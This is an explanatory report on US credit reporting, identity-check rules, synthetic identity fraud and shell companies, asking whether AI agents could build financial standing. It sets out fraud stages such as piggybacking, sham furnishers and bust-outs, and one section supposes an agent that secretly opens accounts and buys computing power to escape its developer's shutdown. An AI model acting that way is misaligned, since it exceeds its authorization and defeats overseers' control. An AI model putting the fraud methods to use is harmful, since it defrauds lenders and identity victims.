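# AI agents and the slow build-up of credit and financial standing

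## Credit files, identity checks and AI agents

Lenders in the United States mostly deal with strangers, so they look for evidence that an applicant exists and for a record of how the applicant has handled earlier debts. Financial standing, meaning the accounts, credit history and reputation that make others willing to lend to someone or deal with them, builds up slowly from such records. In synthetic identity fraud, criminals invent a person, spend months or years building a good credit history in that person's name, then borrow to the limit and disappear.

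Much of that work consists of filling in forms, paying small bills on time and waiting. AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little human direction, are suited to such tasks. Whether an agent could earn lenders' trust over time, as people have done using invented identities, and whether anyone would notice, depends on how lenders decide whom to trust.

### Credit files and scores

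A credit bureau is a company that collects borrowing and repayment records and sells reports and scores to lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a government regulator, lists three big nationwide ones: Equifax, TransUnion and Experian. Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025) explains that their data come from "furnishers", including lenders and debt collectors, who send regular updates on their customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023) says that furnishing is voluntary and costs the furnisher money, and that a firm that reports to one bureau need not report to the others. The same borrower can therefore have a full record at one bureau and a patchy one at another.

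A credit file is the bureau's record on one identity, and a tradeline is the entry in that file for one credit account. According to FICO (2023), the company behind the most widely used US credit score, most lenders report each account's type, opening date, limit or loan amount, balance and payment history. The file also shows inquiries (lenders' requests to see it) from the past two years, bankruptcies from court records and overdue debts from collection agencies. Insurers and employers use bureau information too, as Georgetown University notes, so a good file is useful even to someone who does not plan to borrow.

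A credit file belongs to an identity, which is not quite the same thing as a person. The bureau's staff never meet the person a file describes. The bureau matches each incoming report to a file by the name, number and address on it, and this can go wrong even for real people. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, screened out suspected "fragment files", pieces of a borrower's history that the bureau had not joined to the main record.

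From the file comes the score. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* describes a three-digit number that predicts how likely someone is to repay a debt as agreed. The minimum contents of a scorable file are surprisingly modest. myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* gives three conditions:

- at least one account has been open for six months or more;
- a lender has reported on at least one account within the past six months;
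- nothing on the file indicates that the person has died.

One account can meet both of the first two conditions. A credit card opened six months ago that the issuer still reports is enough for a score, though not necessarily a good one.

FICO defends the six-month wait by arguing that scores based on sparse or outdated data predict repayment less reliably. By its count, about 2.5 million people at any time have opened a first account too recently to qualify. Another 16.2 million have files that have gone stale. Of these, about 7.4 million stopped using credit (their median age is 73), and the other 8.8 million lost access to it, mostly after financial trouble. FICO is defending its own product against rivals that will score borrowers who have not yet made a payment, and the six-month threshold is its own rule. Still, a borrower relying only on their own account cannot shorten the wait, and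 has to keep the account active afterwards.

Kambara estimated that in December 2020, 87.5 percent of US adults had a credit file with a score, 5.9 percent had a stale file and 3.9 percent had a file with too little in it. The remaining 2.7 percent, about 7 million people, were "credit invisible", with no record beyond, at most, a lender's inquiry. The CFPB had earlier put the invisible share for 2010 at 11 percent, but its data omitted people whose records held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, and the corrected figure is 5.8 percent. An empty file has therefore become rarer and slightly more useful to a lender judging whether an applicant is real, but it is far from proof of fraud. About 17 million adults had no file or too thin a file, and a lender who turned them all away would refuse many real young people and newcomers to keep out a few invented applicants.

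### What a bank must find out about a customer

A credit history is evidence about repayment. Whether a real person stands behind it is a separate matter, and US law makes that the bank's job to establish. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps by which a financial firm works out who its customer is. For American banks the core of them is the Customer Identification Program, which Congress called for in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and regulators wrote into rules in 2003. The current text is in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before opening an account, a bank must normally obtain at least these four things:

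- a name;
- a date of birth, if the customer is an individual;
- an address, which for a company means a principal place of business or other physical location;
- an identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer identification number (for most individuals, the Social Security number) and for a foreigner may instead be the number of a passport or similar government document.

The bank must also have procedures for checking these details that let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It may do the check within a reasonable time after the account opens, and it largely chooses the method. It can look at documents such as a driver's license or passport. It can also skip documents and contact the customer, ask other financial institutions for references, or compare the customer's details with a public database or a credit bureau's data. For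 cases where the bank cannot form a reasonable belief, its written procedures should cover when to refuse or close the account, what the customer may do with it in the meantime, and when to file a suspicious activity report with the government.

Checking a name against bureau data can be circular, because the data consist largely of lenders' reports on customers they have already accepted. If one lender accepts an invented name, its reports become part of the data that the next bank uses to check that name. Banks do not have to rely on this comparison alone, and careful ones will not. But the law does not require a fingerprint or a meeting in person, and a bank can meet the legal minimum using only records.

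Regulators recently relaxed one part of the collection requirement. For more than twenty years, a bank opening a credit card account could get the customer's details from a third party, such as a credit bureau, instead of from the customer. In June 2025 the FDIC (2025), which insures US bank deposits, and two other regulators let the banks they supervise get the taxpayer number this way for every type of account. On July 31 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did the same for the banks it supervises, according to King & Spalding's *Fed Follows Earlier OCC, FDIC and NCUA Orders*. The agencies reasoned that years of data breaches had made customers reluctant to type a full Social Security number into a website, and that better tools for verifying identity now exist. One bank trade association cautioned that the outside vendors' services were not really meant to prevent fraud or verify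 customers.

The agencies' main evidence was a review of banks' filings by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which found no added illicit-finance risk from the method of collection alone. That is reassuring about crimes that banks recognize and report, but it is much weaker evidence about invented customers, because a bank that mistakes one for an ordinary bad debtor has no reason to report anything.

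In 2026 US policy moved slightly toward stricter identity checks. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, an executive order of May 19, gave the Treasury and the financial regulators 180 days to consider stronger customer identification rules. FinCEN's proposal of November 17 covers only the checks on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the bank regulators, would require identity checks by companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Neither proposal changes the four items a bank must collect from an individual.

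In countries with a national identity register, such as Sweden and Estonia, the state gives each resident a unique personal number, and residents can prove who they are online with an electronic identity linked to it. A bank there can check whether an applicant is in the register, so a fraudster would need a false entry or control of a real person's credentials. The United States has no such register. The Social Security number began in the 1930s as a way to track workers' earnings and only later became a general identifier. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud*, guidance for the payments industry, lists reliance on that number among the conditions that help people create false identities, along with frequent data breaches, the way credit applications work and limited verification.

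### Synthetic identity fraud and identity theft

For years American firms disagreed about what counted as synthetic identity fraud and categorized the resulting losses differently. The Federal Reserve announced a common definition on April 6, 2021, after a group of 12 fraud experts had worked on it since the previous fall. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as putting together pieces of personal data to invent a "person or entity", with the aim of dishonestly obtaining some "personal or financial gain". The pieces may be real, invented or a mixture. Some, such as a name, date of birth and Social Security number, normally identify one person when combined. Others, such as a mailing address, phone number or email account, only make the identity more believable. The definition also covers made-up companies, since it includes the word "entity".

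The definition does not require default. The focus group listed four common uses of synthetic identities, and only one is running up debts with no intention of repaying. A person with a bad credit record may use one to look creditworthy again. Someone who cannot or will not use their own details may use one to get a job, an apartment or a bank account, and may pay every bill; the group called this "fraud for living". The fourth use is to hide other crimes, such as money laundering.

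The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) explains why the experts based the definition on the identity rather than on how the customer pays. Conventional fraud models rely mainly on payment data, but an invented customer can pay normally until they default, and the loss then looks like any other bad loan. The definition is voluntary, so it helps only firms that choose to classify their losses by it.

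In ordinary identity theft, the thief borrows in the name of a real person, who sooner or later sees a strange charge or gets a call from a debt collector, and complains. With a synthetic identity, the name on the account belongs to nobody, so the lender has to discover the fraud alone. Even when the Social Security number belongs to a real person, the bills and statements go to the invented person's address, and the number's owner may hear nothing for years. *How Fed aims to help lenders spot synthetic identity fraud*, in National Mortgage News, reported that risk managers and law enforcement were poorly prepared for this because they had historically concentrated on traditional identity theft.

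### Whom an agent acts for

Most current AI agents are built around a language model. Software shows the model the state of a web page or an inbox, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and reports the result. This repeats until the task is finished. Such tasks include filling in an application and paying a bill. Some companies already sell accounts and cards for agents to use.

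An agent cannot be a US bank's customer in its own right. A program has no date of birth or taxpayer number, and the identification rule covers individuals and entities such as corporations, partnerships and trusts. Every account is supposed to have an account holder, the person or company legally responsible for it, regardless of who or what operates it. An agent can therefore build financial standing only through a real person, a company or a fabricated identity. The danger depends mostly on whom the agent is working for.

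The agent may be working for a criminal, who chooses the aim and takes the money while the agent does the clerical work of maintaining the invented identities. The crime is familiar, but cheaper labor could perhaps let one fraudster manage many more identities than before. There is still a person with a motive, whom investigators can look for and a court can punish.

An agent may also operate a real customer's account with that person's permission, for example to pay household bills or apply for a business card. This is legitimate, but it complicates banks' fraud checks because software that fills in forms for an honest customer can look much like software that fills them in for a thief. A bank that blocks every automated applicant will wrongly flag genuine customers as suspicious (false positives), and it will flag more of them as people hand more of their paperwork to agents.

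An agent may also act for no one, gathering money or credit without the knowledge or consent of any person or company. Its developer might have lost control of it, or it might have kept a business account running after the owner thought the project was over. Whether an agent is acting for someone depends on permission, whatever name is on the account. If an owner authorizes an agent to pay invoices, and it opens and conceals a second account in the owner's name, it is acting for no one when it uses that second account. The Federal Reserve's definition fits such an agent badly, because the agent may not fabricate a person and it is hard to say whose "personal or financial gain" is at stake. If the agent needs the account to stay open, it may also never miss a payment, like the people in the "fraud for living" category.

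An agent that acts for no one is a concern in the study of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of whole societies, because of what it could do with money. It could rent computing power and run there outside its developer's control. It could also pay for online services and for human help, including with physical tasks that software cannot do, and credit would let it spend more than it has earned. A developer normally stops a misbehaving system by switching off the machines it runs on, but this fails if the system has paid for other machines elsewhere. An agent could seek money without valuing it for its own sake, because money is useful for almost any goal.

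The weight of this argument is open to dispute. The limit on a new credit card is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, and a bank can freeze an account in minutes once it has a reason to. An agent capable enough to be dangerous might also find it quicker to steal money or computing power than to wait six months for a first credit score. But theft, unlike keeping an account in good standing, usually leaves a victim who complains. Waiting also takes little effort for software, which can leave an account alone between payments.

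## How a synthetic identity gains credit and is cashed out

In 2019 the Federal Reserve published two papers on how criminals turn an invented name into credit they can spend. *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* covers the causes and stages of the fraud, and *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* covers detection. Both are based on what fraud experts told the Federal Reserve and on estimates by companies that sell fraud detection, so the sequence they describe is a composite of many schemes, and individual cases vary.

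### A file from a rejected application

The scheme begins with an application for credit in the name of someone who does not exist. The lender asks one or more bureaus for the applicant's history, learns that there is none, and typically turns the application down. But when a bureau receives the lender's request and cannot match the details to anyone on record, it treats the applicant as a new person and automatically creates a file, which remains even after the application is rejected.

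After the lender declines the application, the bureau has a file containing the personal details and a dated inquiry. The file shows only that somebody entered those details in a form. But the next lender will find a file where the first found nothing, and its details will match the new application because the same person supplied both. The Federal Reserve describes the file as the identity's "proof" of existence.

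A credit file opened by a rejected application is fairly weak proof that the applicant exists. The file contains no accounts and cannot produce a FICO score, and the CFPB would count a real person with such a file as credit invisible. A bureau could perhaps refuse to open a file until a lender had approved the applicant, but young people and immigrants also enter the credit system through a first application, and many of them are rejected too.

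The file can do more harm when its Social Security number belongs to a real person, usually a child or an elderly or homeless person, who is unlikely to check a credit report. Bureaus and lenders generally presume that whoever first establishes credit under a number is its rightful holder. Someone whose number was used in childhood may not discover the problem until they apply for a student loan or first car loan at 18. They then have to prove their identity when the existing file is years older than their own borrowing.

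### The first approval and the repaid balances

The fraudster applies to different lenders until one approves, sometimes a high-risk lender that accepts applicants others refuse. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company that the Federal Reserve cites, estimates that more than half of these fraudsters apply online. Others go to a branch with false documents, so meeting an applicant in person does not prove that the identity is real.

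When the approving lender opens an account and reports it, the file gains its first tradeline, with an opening date, a limit and a balance. This is better evidence than an inquiry because a firm has put its own money at risk. Other lenders can reasonably infer that someone has already checked this customer. But they cannot see how good the check was, and the first lender may have relied partly on comparing the application with the file that an earlier rejection created.

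For months, the fraudster makes small purchases on the account and pays them off. The lender records on-time payments, and the bureau records an account in good standing. The borrowing and repayment are real. Only the identity in the record is false, and scoring models do not verify identity. Once the account is six months old, the file can meet FICO's minimum for a score.

A good score brings higher limits and more accounts, because lenders make money from customers who borrow more and repay. The Federal Reserve points out that a lender's automated marketing may even send a pre-approved offer to a synthetic identity with a high score. Each lender sees the accounts and limits that others have already granted and extends a little more credit based on them, so no single lender has to make a large mistake.

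Building up the identity's credit can take months or years. Until the fraudster stops paying, the account is a sleeper account that earns the lender fees and perhaps interest.

### Borrowing someone else's history

A new file can also take on the history of an older account. A cardholder may add an authorized user, who can spend on the account but normally owes the card issuer nothing. Many issuers report the account on both people's files.

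The practice arose in large part from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a law against discrimination in lending. At the time, many married women had little or no credit history because the accounts they used were in their husbands' names. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders that report to bureaus to report an account under both spouses' names if both may use it. Lenders that consider credit history must also consider such accounts when either spouse applies for credit. Many issuers did not distinguish spouses from other authorized users, so parents could also pass on a good credit history to their children.

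Avery, Brevoort and Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2010) that people with thin or short credit files had the most to gain from being added to another person's card account. A newly created synthetic identity has such a file, with little other history to weigh against the added account. Someone else's ten-year-old card can give it an age and a payment record that its own accounts would take years to build.

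Brokers began paying cardholders with good credit to add strangers as authorized users, a practice known as piggybacking. In 2007 FICO announced that its next scoring formula would ignore authorized-user accounts. It reversed the decision the following year, after objections that the change would hurt the spouses the law was meant to help. FICO said it would instead try to filter out purchased accounts, which scoring models and bureaus can't easily distinguish from those shared with family members.

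The Federal Reserve reports an ID Analytics estimate that nearly half of synthetic identities use piggybacking, in which a cardholder adds them to an account as an authorized user. The cardholder can also be a well-established synthetic identity. The resulting credit record suggests to later lenders that the new borrower has a relative or partner who trusts them with a card. Sham businesses can also extend credit to an invented person and report it to credit bureaus. If the estimate is right, slightly more than half of synthetic identities don't use piggybacking, so preventing it would slow the fraud but not end it.

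### The bust-out

Eventually the fraudster borrows up to the limit on every account and stops paying. They take the credit as cash advances or spend it on goods that are easy to resell, such as electronics and gold. Some fraudsters increase the payout, for example by falsely claiming to be victims of identity theft so that the lender reverses the charges.

The lender's records now show a customer with a good history whose balance jumped and whose payments stopped. When the lender gives up on the debt, it writes it off (a charge-off), and the credit bureau adds this to the file. The record still looks like a real person's, because people who lose a job or fall ill also live on their credit cards for a while and then default. The Federal Reserve found that lenders often learn the identity is fake only when their collections teams look for the debtor and find nobody.

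### Social Security numbers and data breaches

Lenders in other countries also build up trust from records, but the Federal Reserve considered synthetic identities more common in the United States. It attributed the difference mainly to the country's reliance on fixed personal details, above all the Social Security number. The number normally stays the same for life and contains nothing that ties it to a name or a face, so anyone who knows it can enter it on a form.

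The Social Security Administration has a record of the name and birth date that go with each Social Security number. It began confirming matches for paying subscribers in 2008. But in 2019 it still required written consent from the number's holder, and the Federal Reserve reported that an answer usually took several days. By then, lenders were approving many applications almost instantly.

Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number, called the area number, indicated where it had been issued, and the remaining digits followed a predictable order over time. A lender could therefore notice when a number did not fit an applicant's account of where and when they had grown up. On June 25, 2011, the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random to protect their integrity and make the supply of nine-digit numbers last longer. Lenders cannot use geographic checks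 on numbers issued since then, and they find it harder to spot a number that the agency has never issued.

Two vendors' figures suggest that randomization mattered. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40 percent of synthetic identities use a randomized number. LexisNexis, which sells identity data, found a dramatic rise after 2011 in the number of people who first appeared in its records through a credit bureau, including an 800 percent increase in 2015. The number of new identities from births and immigration stayed roughly constant over the same period. However, the LexisNexis count would also include real people whose first record was a credit application. Randomization removed a useful check, but the fraud was well established before it, and by ID Analytics' estimate most synthetic identities do not use randomized numbers.

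Data breaches supply the real details that go into many synthetic identities. US breaches exposed more than 446 million personal records in 2018, 126 percent more than the year before, according to a count by the nonprofit Identity Theft Resource Center that the Federal Reserve used. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) reports that 78 percent of US breaches in 2025 exposed full Social Security numbers, up from 43 percent in 2020. But a criminal who makes up a Social Security number does not need a breach, and a working adult's stolen details may be worth more for ordinary identity theft. Breaches probably contribute most to synthetic identity fraud when they expose children's Social Security numbers.

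### The British pattern

In Britain the fraud follows much the same course without a Social Security number. British lenders and bureaus identify people mainly by name, date of birth and address history, and use the electoral register as a check. TransUnion's *Looking Ahead*, a list of predictions for 2026 from its UK fraud team, describes criminals who begin with a mobile phone contract, an insurance policy or a small loan, keep up the payments until larger products become available, and then default. The starting point differs somewhat from the American one, since the first account may be with a phone company or an insurer.

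It is very unclear how common this is in Britain. TransUnion says that as many as 5 million UK consumers may be synthetic. According to a note in its *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the figure comes from applying one well-known bank's "exposure rate of 0.079%" to a population of about 69 million, but that gives only about 55,000 people. A rate of 7.9 percent would give a little over 5 million, so the percent sign may be a mistake. Even with the right rate, one bank's customers are a poor basis for an estimate that covers the whole population, including children.

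LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Uncovering the Hidden Threat* puts the number of synthetic identities in Britain at 3 million and reports that high-risk ones have increased by more than 500 percent since 2020. Claims Mag's *‘Frankenstein’ identities pose a multi-billion pound fraud threat* adds that the company estimated the potential cost to business at £4.2 billion or more and analysed more than 72 million consumer profiles. That is more than Britain's population, so the data must contain duplicates, outdated records or people who have left, and a model could mistake some of these for synthetic identities. LexisNexis also sells tools for finding synthetic identities. The British evidence supports the claim that the fraud can work without a universal ID number, but it cannot show whether the fraud is rarer in Britain than in the United States.

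### The New Jersey ring

The best-documented American case became public on February 5, 2013, when federal agents arrested 13 people in four states and prosecutors in New Jersey unsealed charges against 18. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, the ring had created more than 7,000 false identities and used them to obtain over 25,000 credit cards. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million.

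Prosecutors described three steps, which they called making up, pumping up and running up. The ring made up an identity by forging documents and creating a credit file at the major credit bureaus. It pumped up the identity's credit by feeding the bureaus false information, and then it ran up debts that it never repaid.

In the middle step, the ring did much more than patiently repay credit. According to the Federal Reserve, it set up about 80 sham companies that did little or no real business. Some acted as furnishers, reporting to the bureaus credit that the invented people had supposedly received and repaid. They also backdated accounts so that recently invented people appeared to be long-standing customers. Some members of the ring created fake tradelines and sold them to other members. The bureaus accepted these reports as accurate and added them to the files, where they looked like any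 other company's reports.

The ring also used the slower methods. It obtained thousands of cards with low limits and raised the limits through small purchases and regular payments. It placed classified ads offering to pay consumers to add its invented people as authorized users, and the cardholders who answered did not know what they were helping with. In another New Jersey charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice says conspirators likewise kept cards in good standing "long enough to establish the creditworthiness" of the identities and then busted out.

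The ring needed merchants to turn the cards into cash. A business that takes cards has an account with a merchant processor, which supplies the terminal, collects the money from the card companies and passes it on, minus a fee. The sham companies charged the fraudulent cards for sales that never took place and kept the proceeds. Several real businesses, including jewelry stores in Jersey City, did the same for a share. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts, much of it withdrawn in cash. The ring wired millions of dollars to seven countries, including Pakistan, Canada and Japan.

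All this took a great deal of human work. The ring maintained more than 1,800 houses, apartments and post office boxes to receive mail for the invented people, or roughly one for every four identities. It spent millions of dollars on these addresses and on credit reports for the identities. State labor records showed no legitimate employment in the previous five years for many of the defendants, so for some of them the fraud may have been a full-time job. American Banker's *Credit Card Crime Ring Stole $200 Million, Prosecutors Say* quotes Paul Fishman, the US attorney in charge, who said much of the work was "very painstaking" and "took a long time". He added that many people with lower-level roles had not yet been caught, so more than 18 people did the work.

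Members had different roles. When he pleaded guilty later in 2013, Tahir Lodhi admitted that he had directed others in creating the identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Pleads Guilty*. Babar Qureshi took finished cards to complicit merchants, charged large amounts and received part of the money. Fishman had named Qureshi as a leader at the time of the arrests, but the department's *Middlesex County, New Jersey, Man Gets Over Three Years In Jail* describes only this narrower role.

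Accounts differ on how long the fraud ran. Fishman dated its start to 2007 or earlier. *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring* (Bobkoff, 2013), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, said it had lasted at least six years, and the Federal Reserve says ten years. By all three accounts, the ring was operating well before the Social Security Administration randomized its numbers. It used numbers the agency had not issued, and the geographic checks of the time did not stop it.

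The Justice Department did not disclose in its announcement what first drew attention to the ring. By the February arrests, the investigation had gone on for more than 18 months and had already led to four other arrests and the seizure of over $2 million in gold from a jewelry store. Card companies helped investigators work out which accounts belonged to real people. Merchant processors had repeatedly shut down the ring's accounts for fraud, but each time the ring formed new companies and applied for new terminals. The suspicious activity was visible at the cash-out stage, where money moved through shops with few real sales, and closing one shop's account did not expose the thousands of credit files behind it.

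Investigators found a separate New Jersey card ring through a similarly ordinary lead. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, the investigation began when Wells Fargo referred a bad-check case to postal inspectors.

Most of the defendants in the 2013 case pleaded guilty, and prosecutors dropped a few indictments. Lodhi received 80 months in prison and a $25,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Qureshi was sentenced to 46 months in January 2017, nearly four years after his arrest. Confirmed losses averaged about $8,000 per card and $29,000 per identity. Some industry experts speculate that the true losses were close to $1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve.

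### What the loss estimates count

The most widely repeated national figure is the consultancy Auriemma Group's estimate that synthetic identity fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. The estimate, now ten years old, counts losses that lenders had already suffered and excludes auto lenders and merchants' losses on store cards. Auriemma put the average written-off balance at more than $15,000 and the fraud's share of all credit losses at up to 20 percent. Dividing the total by the average implies roughly 400,000 cases that year, more than fifty times the number of identities in the New Jersey ring.

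TransUnion publishes a more recent figure for a different measure, "exposure", which is the total credit available to suspected synthetic identities on auto loans, bank credit cards, retail credit cards and unsecured personal loans. This is what lenders could lose if every one of those identities busted out, and some never will. Banking Exchange's *Lenders Increasingly Targeted by Fake Identity Scams* notes that the number comes from TransUnion's proprietary formula, so outsiders cannot check which accounts it counts as synthetic.

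In September 2025, TransUnion put US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at more than $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*. TransUnion's 2026 report gives $3.1 billion for the same date. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* gives the latest figure, $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026. *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes $1.5 billion of that to auto lending.

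| Date | TransUnion's estimate of exposure | Auto loans' part of it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| End of 2022 | $2.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| End of 2023 | $3.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| End of 2024 | $3.1 billion (first given as $3.3 billion) | $2.0 billion |
| End of 2025 | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

Exposure has fallen by more than a fifth since its peak at the end of 2024. The fall in the first half of 2026 is no larger than the revision to the 2024 figure, so it may mean little, but the fall during 2025 was bigger. TransUnion suggests that criminals may be moving to less prepared industries, such as healthcare, education and telecommunications. That is possible, but lenders may also have become better at turning synthetic applicants away. TransUnion sells fraud detection, so it has some reason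 to prefer the more worrying explanation.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Without auto loans, which Auriemma did not count, TransUnion's estimate of lenders' exposure at the end of 2024 was only about $1.1 billion. For lenders to lose $6 billion a year at that level of exposure, criminals would have to default on the full amount and build it up again more than five times a year, but each synthetic identity takes months or years to develop. The fraud may have shrunk a lot since 2016, Auriemma may have counted many ordinary defaulters as synthetic, or TransUnion's formula may miss most of the synthetic accounts. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which explanation is right.

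Forecasts are even less reliable. The consultancy Deloitte projects losses of $23 billion a year by 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender*. That would be nearly four times Auriemma's figure and almost ten times the total that TransUnion now considers at risk.

### Why lenders book the fraud as bad debt

Much of this uncertainty comes from how lenders record their losses. A lender that has lost $15,000 on an unpaid card can record a credit loss, meaning that the customer promised to repay and then could not, or a fraud loss, meaning that the customer never intended to repay. After a bust-out, the account looks much like a credit loss, and the Federal Reserve found that lenders often misclassify it for this reason.

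A lender would have to spend money going back through the application to establish that the borrower never existed, and the debt is very unlikely to be recovered either way. Many lenders choose not to spend more on an account they have already written off. They may sell the debt for a fraction of its value to a collection agency, which then looks for the same nonexistent borrower. A lender that did investigate might also have to admit that an invented customer had passed its identity checks, which can bring fines.

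Whether a lender labels a default as fraud or as bad debt matters mainly for the accounts that are still open, since the money already lent is gone either way. A lender that recognizes the fraud can search for other accounts with the same address, Social Security number or other details, and perhaps freeze them before they bust out. If it sees only a bad debtor, it has no reason to look. The mislabeled account also adds nothing to the lender's fraud models, or trains them to classify similar customers as honest people who had bad luck. After seven years the bureaus delete the default from the file, and the fraudster can try to build up the same identity again.

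## How shell companies and online accounts gain trust

A company can own property and take on debt in its own name, so it can build up financial standing separately from its owners. A shell company has little or no real business. Many are legal, such as a company that exists only to hold a building, but the New Jersey ring's sham businesses were shells too. On paper, a shell with a registration, a bank account and a few paid invoices looks much like a real small firm with little activity.

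### How a company builds a record

To create a company in the United States, a person files a short document with a state government and pays a fee. Most states do not ask who will own the company. The company then needs an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Banks and brokers generally require this number before they open an account, according to JD Supra's *IRS Updates Instructions to Application*.

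A company usually first has to give the federal government a person's name when it applies for a tax number. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires the applicant to name a "responsible party", who controls the company and manages its money, and to give that person's own taxpayer number. A nominee, someone with only limited authority to act while the company is being set up, does not qualify. The responsible party could once be another company, but since 2019 the IRS has accepted only individuals, except for government entities. *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019), an alert from the law firm Nossaman, warned that the change could delay new companies, especially those formed from abroad.

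With a bank account, the company can start to buy on credit. Suppliers often deliver first and send an invoice due in 30 days or so, which amounts to a small loan. Some report to a business credit bureau how promptly the customer pays. Dun & Bradstreet, the best known bureau, keeps a file on each company under a unique nine-digit number. Its PAYDEX score, from 1 to 100, summarizes how promptly a company pays its suppliers, with larger bills counting for more. A company that pays on the due date scores about 80.

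Suppliers contribute to a business credit file, so it can look good before any bank has lent to the company. These suppliers have little reason to ask who owns the company, and the federal rule on identifying owners does not apply to them. The rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and some futures firms, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026).

A small company's record gives lenders little evidence, so they often ask the owner for a personal guarantee, a promise to repay the company's debt from the owner's own money. They then also check the owner's personal credit file. This is meant to tie the loan to a real person, but it is only as reliable as the lender's ability to tell real people from synthetic ones.

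### What US banks must learn about a company's owners

Until 2018, a US bank could open an account for a company without finding out who was behind it. In FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the agency argued that this let criminals use the financial system anonymously. Its new rule, which banks had to follow from May 11, 2018, requires them to identify a company's beneficial owners. The text in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines these as:

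- each individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or through other companies;
- one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it, such as the chief executive.

In FinCEN's example of indirect ownership, Betty holds 20 percent of a company through one firm and 16⅔ percent through another. Her total is above the 25 percent threshold, so the bank must identify her. It doesn't have to identify Carl and Diane, who hold 16⅔ percent each. A company with five equal owners has nobody above the threshold, but it must still name a manager. An ordinary company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners.

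The bank collects the same four details about each of these people as it does about an individual customer, and it must verify that the person is who the company says. It has to do much less to check whether that person really owns or runs the company. Whoever opens the account supplies the names and certifies that they are correct to the best of their knowledge. The bank may rely on that certification unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. FinCEN does not allow companies to name "straw men", but it makes the company responsible for naming the right people.

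An honest owner who lets an AI agent handle the company's paperwork passes this check easily, because the rule concerns who owns and controls the company, not who fills in the forms. But an agent acting for no one would have to misuse a real person's name or invent someone, and a bank's ordinary identity checks might then expose it.

FinCEN loosened the rule slightly in an order of February 13, 2026. Banks previously had to identify a company's owners each time it opened another account. Now they need to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, which is fair when nothing has changed. But if a company changes hands between accounts, the bank now depends more on noticing the change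 on its own.

The proposal of November 17 would make this relief permanent. It would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risks warrant it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, as a substitute. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) traces these changes to the May executive order and its concern with undocumented immigrants. The changes would do little about invented owners, because American synthetic identities rely mainly on Social Security numbers, which banks would still accept.

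### The federal register that covered 32 million companies

Congress had also wanted the government to keep its own record of who owns American companies. It passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, and FinCEN's reporting rule took effect three years later. The rule required about 32 million companies to report their owners, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

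The register barely got started. Courts blocked the rule for a time in late 2024 and early 2025, and on March 2, 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or domestic companies. On March 26, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The rule then covered only about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies it originally covered.

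FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that are still covered must report their foreign owners but not their American ones. FinCEN will also search the database once and delete what it holds on domestic companies and on people it reasonably believes are American. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security".

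Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database in their own checks. It would have had limits, because companies supplied the information themselves and a dishonest owner could have given the Treasury and the bank the same false information. Still, a bank could have compared two statements made at different times. Now it has only what the customer tells it and whatever it can find elsewhere. Banks must still identify owners, so for most domestic companies, federal rules require a human name mainly on the tax application and when the company opens a bank account.

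### Identity checks on British directors

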